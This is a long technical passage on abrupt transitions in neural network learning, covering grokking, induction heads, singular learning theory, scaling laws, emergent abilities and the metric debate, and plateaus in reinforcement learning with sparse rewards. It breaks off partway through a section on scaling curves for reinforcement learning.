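During a plateau on sparse parity, gradient descent gradually amplifies the relevant weights, according to a 2022 analysis by Boaz Barak and colleagues. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew throughout the plateau, while the loss barely changed. Researchers call such a quantity a hidden progress measure. Barak and colleagues also tested, on a range of networks including transformers, whether the network was instead trying sets of input bits at random until it found the right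 one, as the plateau seems to suggest. A random search has no memory, so the drop would be equally likely at every moment and the waiting times would vary widely between runs. The observed times clustered too closely for that.

In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) measured how useful the hidden changes already are by training a two-layer ReLU network on targets that depend on a few directions in the input. During training, Kumar tracked how well the directions that most affect the network's output lined up with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how large the error was after freezing the hidden units and fitting new output weights. For one target with two relevant directions, the alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, averaged over 50 starts. The refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the network's own loss was still close to its starting value of 1.

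The loss stayed flat because the weights were still too small for the hidden units to change the network's predictions noticeably, even though the units were already pointing in useful directions. Kumar also proved that alignment can improve by at least 0.5 and refitted error by more than 0.399 during the plateau, before the loss falls. The proof requires bell-curve inputs, exact slopes and a specific family of targets that doesn't include the example above. It may also require very large networks and extremely small starting weights.

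### Transitions in transformers

Transformers trained on more natural tasks also change abruptly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives grokking and the formation of induction heads as examples. In both cases, researchers have tested what causes the change as well as tracking the loss curve.

Grokking is a delayed improvement on examples that a network has not trained on. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in 2022 in a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all possible questions and answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the other half in the first 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to do as well on them. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the training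 set was close to the smallest that worked, removing 1% of the examples lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did addition modulo 113. The trained network turned each number into a rotation, combined the rotations and read off the answer. It had first memorised the training questions. The rotation method then grew for about 8,000 passes through the data, while the error on unseen questions stayed high. That error dropped only once the memorised answers faded. The fading was caused by weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. This favours the rotation method, which works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not show this delayed drop, known as grokking.

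Grokking differs from the plateaus described above because the training loss is already low, so the network isn't stuck at a high saddle. Large starting weights can lengthen the delay before the network generalizes. Ziming Liu and colleagues used unusually large ones to produce grokking on images of handwritten digits. The delay shrinks or disappears when there is plenty of data. Large language models see most of their text only a few times, so the extreme delays in these experiments are a poor guide to how they learn in general.

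An induction head continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text. If the first half of an unusual name appears again in a document, the head finds what followed it last time and predicts the same continuation. This takes two components in different layers. One marks each word with the word before it, and the other searches those marks for the current word. Neither is much use for this purpose without the other, much like the weights a and b in the linear network.

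In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked how these heads formed in 34 transformers. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than at the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this gap rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, to about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to assigning the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step mechanism, did not change in this way.

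To test whether induction heads caused the transition, the researchers altered the architecture so that each position automatically received some information from the previous one. One-layer models then made the transition too, and two-layer models made it earlier. Disabling induction heads in small trained models also removed much of their ability to use earlier text. For larger models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as this ability improves. In a small artificial task, Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024) fixed parts of the network's activity during training and found three interacting sub-mechanisms that together produced the sudden change.

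Something similar happens with grammar. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Around 20,000 steps into training, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and scores on grammar tests jumped later. When the researchers penalised this kind of attention throughout training, the model did worse on grammar, so the attention pattern helped cause the later jump. However, suppressing it only briefly at the start produced a slightly better final model. An abrupt transition can thus lock in one solution and keep the model from learning others.

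These transitions affect particular abilities, and the total loss of a large model can stay smooth when many of them overlap.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches transitions through the amount of data. It considers all settings of the weights at once and asks which region of the landscape explains n examples best. Lower scores are better, and a region's score is approximately

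n × L + λ × ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set to get near that loss. In a round bowl such as x² + y², demanding a loss 100 times closer to the minimum shrinks the acceptable area 100-fold, and λ is 1. In a straight groove such as x², where y makes no difference, the area shrinks only tenfold, and λ is ½. Networks have many such grooves, since different weights can produce the same function.

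Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ 5 higher. The simple solution has the better score until 0.01 × n exceeds 5 × ln n, at about 4,170 examples. Beyond that, the complex solution has the better score, so the preferred region switches even though the data grew gradually.

This is hard to apply to a training run. The formula compares regions as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path as the number of steps grows. The formula also leaves out the starting weights, which largely determined the length of the wait in the solved examples above. The theory can suggest which solution will eventually be preferable, but not when training will reach it.

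Some evidence suggests that the link is still useful. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million weights. Changes in λ divided the run into stages that matched changes in the model's behaviour. The model first learned which words follow which, then longer phrases, and later built induction heads. Several boundaries between stages were hard to see in the loss. However, the theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum, and the estimates came from random sampling around weights that may not have been. The model was also tiny by current standards.

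### Whether internal measures can give a warning

In the linear network, measuring u would give plenty of warning. With s = 1 and u starting at one millionth, u grows by a factor of 7.4 every τ, so two early measurements are enough to predict that the feature will be half learned at about 6.9τ. The loss gives no comparable warning, since after 3τ the feature has lowered it by less than 0.1%. Rawal and DeWeese's Γ can even be calculated from the dataset before training, although one trial run is still needed to set the constant.

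In practice, it is hard to know what to measure. Kumar's alignment score requires the true directions, which only the designer of an artificial task knows. Nanda's measures track the rotation method well before the drop in error, but his team found that method by reverse-engineering a network that had already made the transition. In BERT, the attention pattern appeared thousands of steps before the jump in grammar scores, but the researchers who saw it had chosen to look for grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, concludes that methods for explaining those mechanisms have lagged behind the growth in capabilities.

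Some measures, such as the largest change in any weight or the estimated λ, need less prior knowledge. In 2023 Pascal Notsawo and colleagues found that certain oscillations in the loss early in training could predict whether a small network would grok much later. But a general measure may detect a change inside the network without showing which ability will result. It may also rise during changes that never lead to a drop, so its usefulness as a warning depends on how often it gives false alarms in runs whose outcome isn't known in advance.

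## How smooth loss curves coexist with sudden gains on tests

The loss of large language models falls so regularly that developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from much smaller ones, although one might expect a jagged curve from a model that acquires its abilities in separate jumps. Scores on particular tests are harder to forecast, and some stayed at chance through several model sizes before rising steeply.

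### Scaling laws

Researchers call the formulas that predict loss from model size, data or compute scaling laws. For a model with N weights, the usual form is

loss = L∞ + A × N^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest shrinks. This is a power law, so each doubling of N cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage. The formulas for data and compute have the same shape.

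The exponents are small. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured the loss of seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They excluded the largest model from the fit because it did not follow the trend. Across the other six, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by 5.6%, and a tenfold increase lowered it by 17%.

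### A smooth sum of many jumps

The quantization model explains how such a curve could arise from jumps. Michaud and colleagues suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more of the training text than others, and if we rank them from most to least used, the kth skill helps on a share of the text proportional to

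k^(−(α+1)).

The network learns the most-used skills first. In the simplest version, every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the text where it helps. The reducible loss after n skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

(n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α) ÷ α.

This is a power law in n, with exactly the exponent α. When α is 1, the frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the loss falls like this:

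| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Share of the remaining loss that the latest skill removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Each new skill lowers the loss in a sudden drop, but by the hundredth skill the drops are too small to see on a graph. With the exponent measured for Pythia, the skills' frequencies fall off much more slowly, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

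To get a scaling law in model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of weights. A network with twice as many weights then holds twice as many skills, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that the network needs a minimum number of examples of each skill. In the table's example, the hundredth skill is 10,000 times rarer than the first, so it needs 10,000 times as much text. The exponent for data is therefore smaller, α/(α+1). They derive the same exponent for training steps, but according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), this prediction is usually too low, although the one for size can be accurate. *Physics of Skill Learning* also proposes a model in which the time to learn the nth skill is proportional to n. This makes the exponents for size and steps equal, which seems closer to published measurements.

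Michaud and colleagues checked the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 sparse parity problems, the puzzles from the previous section in which a network has to find the few inputs that matter. Each problem depended on 3 of 100 bits, and the problems' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order from the most to the least frequent problem, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

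The evidence from real language models is weaker. For a few tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if predicting the token depends on a single skill. For most tokens, it dropped at several sizes, which could mean that several skills contribute to each prediction, or that there are no discrete skills. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same internal machinery. The sizes of these groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

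The model also takes for granted that skills arrive separately and in order. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, derived this from gradient descent itself. Their network with one hidden layer learns to imitate another network whose units have strengths proportional to 1, 2^(−β), 3^(−β) and so on. They proved that almost nothing happens to the pth unit until a time proportional to p^β, when the network learns it within a comparatively short interval. Once it has done so, that unit drops out of the error and hardly disturbs the learning of the rest. The total squared error falls as

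t^(−(2β−1)/β),

until the network runs out of units of its own. For β = 1, the pth transition comes at a time proportional to p and leaves an error of about 1/p, so the error falls as 1/t. The proof requires bell-curve inputs, units that respond to perpendicular directions, and a target with a long initial plateau for every unit. It shows that sharp transitions and a power law can come out of the same ordinary training run, but says little about whether language models work this way.

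### When jumps would show in the total

The sum is smooth only if there are many skills and their importance varies widely. If a few skills account for most of the loss, it drops visibly as the network learns each one, as in the two-feature linear network whose loss had two plateaus and two drops. Many skills of similar strength don't make the sum smooth either, because the network learns them at about the same time. Ren and colleagues note that if strengths differ only by constant factors, the transitions are not spread out enough to produce a power law.

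Skills that depend on one another could cause a much larger drop. The quantization model treats skills as independent, although Michaud and colleagues think a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Suppose that, in the table's example, skills 11 to 1,000 all require one further skill, and that the network learns them quickly once it has that one. The reducible loss would stay at about 5.8% until the network learned the required skill, then fall quickly to about 0.06%. A power law fitted to the first ten skills would not predict this drop. Induction heads, which help with many predictions and left a bump in the loss curve when they formed, may be a mild example.

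Even when the total loss falls smoothly, the score on a test that draws on only a few skills can jump. This happens if the skills are close together in the ranking, because models acquire them at nearly the same size. If the skills are spread out, the score rises gradually.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent jumps of this kind. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. Some of their examples were:

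| Task | Model family | Weights when scores rose | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully where people often go wrong) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

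The last case shows that people can mistake a plateau for a limit. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale with the same general type of architecture. Some methods of using a model were emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only once models had roughly 100 billion weights.

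Wei and colleagues stress that better data or training can lower these thresholds. This soon happened with another of their examples, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3 rose above chance on MMLU only at 175 billion weights. Within a year of their paper, a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 on it, with less training compute.

### How scoring can create a jump

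In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a test counts an answer only when all its tokens are right, and each token is right with probability p independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is right with probability

p^L.

For a ten-token answer, steady gains per token look very uneven in the final score:

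| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A small test hides early progress. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time. Researchers need tens of thousands of attempts to detect a success rate of one in 10,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* found that small models make important gains on tasks where their ordinary scores barely move.

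However, exact-match scoring alone does not produce a sudden jump. Suppose that the loss per token on some task halves with every tenfold increase in model size. On ten-token answers, a model that starts at 0.6% accuracy would rise to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four tenfold increases. Longer answers would delay this climb but not steepen it, because doubling the length of the answer has the same effect as doubling the loss per token, which one more tenfold increase in size would offset. The result looks like a jump mainly when the tested models are far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues name this as a further cause, and it applies to GPT-3. The four versions they could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so the last step was 26-fold. In the example above, a step of that size could raise accuracy by as much as 35 percentage points.

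Pass marks have a similar effect when a task has no long answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model's ability as a continuous score Z and the test result as the probability that Z exceeds a threshold. How sudden the result looks depends on how much Z varies from question to question. Suppose Z follows a bell curve and its average rises from one point below the threshold to one point above it. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98%. If it is 3, the pass rate rises only from 37% to 63%. A test whose questions are similar in difficulty will therefore tend to show sharper jumps than one whose questions vary widely.

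Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying 2-digit numbers and adding 4-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change, the improvement became gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

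"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model's preferred option is correct and none otherwise. That percentage would be more informative if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

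### Jumps that remain

The choice of metric cannot explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still jumped on this continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

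A metric can also improve smoothly because it measures something other than the ability being tested. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. A steadily improving Brier score may therefore show only that the model is becoming less overconfident. Edit distance has a similar weakness in arithmetic. If the right answer is 8,412, an answer of 1,412 has three of the four digits right but is still useless to almost anyone.

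Snell and colleagues object that the outcome people care about is often all or nothing. A program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a task takes 1,000 steps and no mistake can be corrected, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate of the whole task from 0.004% to 37%. Smooth improvement on individual steps explains this jump, but users still see a sudden gain in what the tool can do.

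A rescaling that makes a curve smooth is useful for forecasting only if someone chooses it in advance and it then gives the right score for a larger model. Once the results are in, anyone can find a rescaling that turns a rising curve into a straight line. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy was still near chance, but they noted that they could not predict from this at what model size accuracy would rise.

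### Loss thresholds

Some of the unpredictability comes from measuring models by size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had the same scores, whether they reached it with more weights or more data.

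On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 11%. The four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct choice, which rose only after the loss passed the same threshold. They suggest that these four tasks are harder than the other eight.

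A loss threshold makes part of the forecast easy, because a scaling law predicts when a model will reach a given loss, such as 2.2. But finding the threshold requires a model that has already passed it. The threshold also depends on the training data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, that differed only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same held-out text, and the second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

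### Predicting a jump in advance

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to find the threshold using only models that still score at chance. They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to improve on the task at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and the more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens. The researchers fine-tuned a series of weak models on different numbers of examples, found the loss at which improvement began for each number, and fitted the curve

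threshold loss = k × (log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt gives a forecast for a larger model without fine-tuning.

A method using OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion weights predicted the thresholds that models with 7 and 13 billion weights later showed. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. The strongest of the small models were then removed to test how early the method would have worked. It could predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test called CoLA, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

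That is a short horizon compared with the 26-fold gap between the two largest versions of GPT-3. Small errors in loss also lead to large errors in the predicted model size. For APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the method placed the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the largest LLaMA 2 model, which had 70 billion weights. On LLaMA 2's scaling law, reaching that threshold would take a model with about 325 billion weights, plausibly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody trained such a model on the same data, so this forecast remains unchecked. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which predicted scores across a 1,000-fold range of compute on tasks where small models were already above chance.

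### Different runs, different abilities

Most scaling curves show only one training run at each size, which can itself produce a jump in the curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training 200 times at each size with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

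Training only one model at each size hides this. Suppose the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, and the size at which it appears depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that on the same task, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. There was also a real threshold, since no model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

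They then tried Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models from Alibaba. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they took a model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near zero because their answers were not in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

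The runs still split into two groups when measured by loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. Their overall training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Runs with nearly the same total loss can therefore differ in whether they have a particular skill, which qualifies the earlier finding that repeated runs end up about equally good. The models were small and the Qwen runs shared most of their starting weights, so it is unclear how often this happens between full-scale runs. The experiments also suggest that luck matters less as models grow, although some of the largest models still learned the wrong rule on a grammar task.

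### How well loss predicts scores now

For models built in a similar way, loss predicts average performance well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average task scores against loss on held-out text for models of different sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data. All the models fell on a single curve. On tasks where small models score near zero, such as GSM8K, the paper measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, which gives partial credit and so still shows progress.

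Scores on single tests are less regular. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, especially for small models, and that averages over several tasks are easier to predict. Fitted curves can still match single-test scores closely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) lists errors of about 0.2% for HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene), 0.5% to 0.8% for PIQA (physical common sense), and 1.5% to 1.7% for MMLU.

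A curve that closely fits past results can still forecast poorly. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve that maps loss to accuracy. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this assumes that average loss is enough to predict accuracy on every task, and that the S-shape is right. Both assumptions can fail. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), larger models of chemical notation had steadily lower loss, but their gains on practical tasks varied widely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably.

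Loss is least reliable for comparing models from different developers. Patel and colleagues tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, would rank on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text scored only 0.36 for agreement with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

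Their alternative is to show a model a worked solution and record how well it predicts each next token, with extra weight on informative places such as rare words. A combination of 80 such measurements reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose it, though setting it up required the models' real scores on other tests. They also used measurements of this kind to forecast a model's accuracy later in its own training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

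This approach can detect progress before a model solves a single problem, which makes it promising for tasks where scores are still at chance. But the model is given the earlier correct steps before it predicts the next one. To solve a problem, it has to produce those steps itself, and one early mistake can ruin the rest. A model can therefore do well on these measurements and still rarely complete the task.

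## Long plateaus when success is rarely rewarded

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the text supplies the correct next word at every position. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts a task, and a program checks the result and returns only a score. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this stage to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so when a model always fails, its scores don't show which attempt came closest.

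A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is 81% when each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, 15% when the probability is 0.01, and 0.16% when it is 0.0001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run that scored exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the base model (the model before reinforcement learning).

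### Why more attempts do not remove the plateau

More attempts per problem would make the occasional success easier to catch, but training would still stall. Suppose a single adjustable number ℓ, the logit, controls the success probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ℓ)).

With unlimited attempts, training could follow the exact slope of the average score, which is p(1 − p). The logit rises at that rate, and p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of ℓ, so

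dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]².

While the success rate p is small, it grows at a rate of nearly p², the same kind of growth that separated the attention heads in simplified attention. The plateau lasts about 1/p₀, where p₀ is the success rate at the start.

If the model is given a worked answer, training can raise the logarithm of p directly, without waiting for the model to succeed by itself. The equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)², which has one fewer factor of p, so p grows exponentially from the start. The table shows how long p takes to reach one half, in the same units of time.

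| Success rate at the start | Wait when learning from reward | Wait when learning from a worked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Learning from reward takes 10,004 units of training time to raise the success rate from 0.01% to 10%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. GRPO shortens the plateau somewhat because it also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which makes a lone success among 16 attempts count about four times as much. The length of the plateau is still inversely proportional to the starting success rate.

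Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same dynamics for a small problem with two situations, each with its own correct action. Learning one situation could also create a plateau in the other. When the two shared a weight that pulled in opposite directions, progress on one lowered the success rate on the other, which then had to be learned from a success rate near zero. Training on the correct actions produced no plateaus, even though the two situations interfered just as much. With eight situations, runs typically passed through several plateaus, whose lengths grew exponentially.

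Even a fairly capable model rarely succeeds at long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer that can already do each step but has to learn to carry them out in order. Beyond a critical length, the initial slope shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The model could still learn the longer tasks from worked answers, since these correct every step separately. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds a similar exponential loss of signal when an agent has to steer to a target far from where it usually ends up.

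### Ways off the plateau

Anything that raises the initial success rate shortens the plateau. Pretraining raises it enormously, since a network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or program. Developers can also show the model some worked solutions first, or supply the beginning of a solution and have the model write only the end. In the 20-step example, supplying the first 15 steps raises the success rate from one in a million to 3%.

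A curriculum adds easier problems so that the model can practise part of the skill before it can do the whole task. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to multiply numbers. When it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps. With only five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned progressively longer problems. With only three, six and nine digits, progress came in delayed jumps, and accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero.

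Their theory explains why the gaps matter. Practice on short problems improves a skill that longer ones also need, but the improvement slows as scores on the short problems approach 100%. If the next length is only a little harder, the model begins to succeed at it while practice on the short problems is still improving that skill. If the gap is large, progress plateaus for a long time, because the model begins to succeed at the longer problems only after practice on the short ones has almost stopped helping.

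Adding easier problems helps only if they also require the skill that the hard problems need. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked the same Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect. Training worked when half the problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes. It failed when the easier graphs had two branches of five nodes, because the model learned to check only two branches. It also failed when they had five branches of two nodes, because a simple lookup solves those graphs without search.

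Process rewards score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. They help if a person or a program can judge a step by itself, but many systems instead score it by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. In the star graph, the model failed from every intermediate step too, so every step got the same low score. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to continue from each step, and the steps got different scores about half the time. The model being trained still learned nothing useful and often repeated the same words until it reached its output limit. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model being trained.

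Partial credit is easier to give in programming, where a solution can pass some tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, rewritten in a programming language they invented. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with hardly any complete solutions.

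Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to all-or-nothing reward. It solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, but it differs from the delayed generalisation described earlier because this model was also failing on its training problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about half of their batches of 768 attempts would contain a success, so a long wait is unsurprising. Partial credit did not help on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution.

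### How a better base model can start a jump

Because the wait is about 1/p, a small difference between base models can determine whether a fixed training budget produces almost no improvement or near-perfect success. After 1,000 units of training in the one-logit example, a base model that starts with a 0.05% success rate reaches only 0.1%, while one that starts at 0.2% reaches 99.8%. Before reinforcement learning, both would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. On a 20-step task, their starting rates correspond to getting each step right about 68% and 73% of the time.

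Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base learned five-digit multiplication with the same method that had left Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at zero, and it learned six-digit multiplication too. The two models differ in generation and training as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show how narrow the threshold is.

The best controlled study of base models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found gradual change. It trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 (1 means identical rankings). Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Weakly pretrained models made limited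 gains from reinforcement learning, but there was no sharp threshold. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

These results are compatible if each problem has its own threshold. The average score over puzzles of many difficulties then rises smoothly, just as total loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. Shen and colleagues also left the hardest group of puzzles out of their average scores because their models rarely solved any, and success was most likely to start suddenly on those puzzles. I therefore expect a better base model to produce sudden gains on narrow tasks with few easier versions, and much smoother gains on broad collections of problems.

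### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether developers can forecast these averages. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, an hour of work by one AI chip being one GPU-hour. They fitted the share of mathematics problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve in compute, C:

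R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

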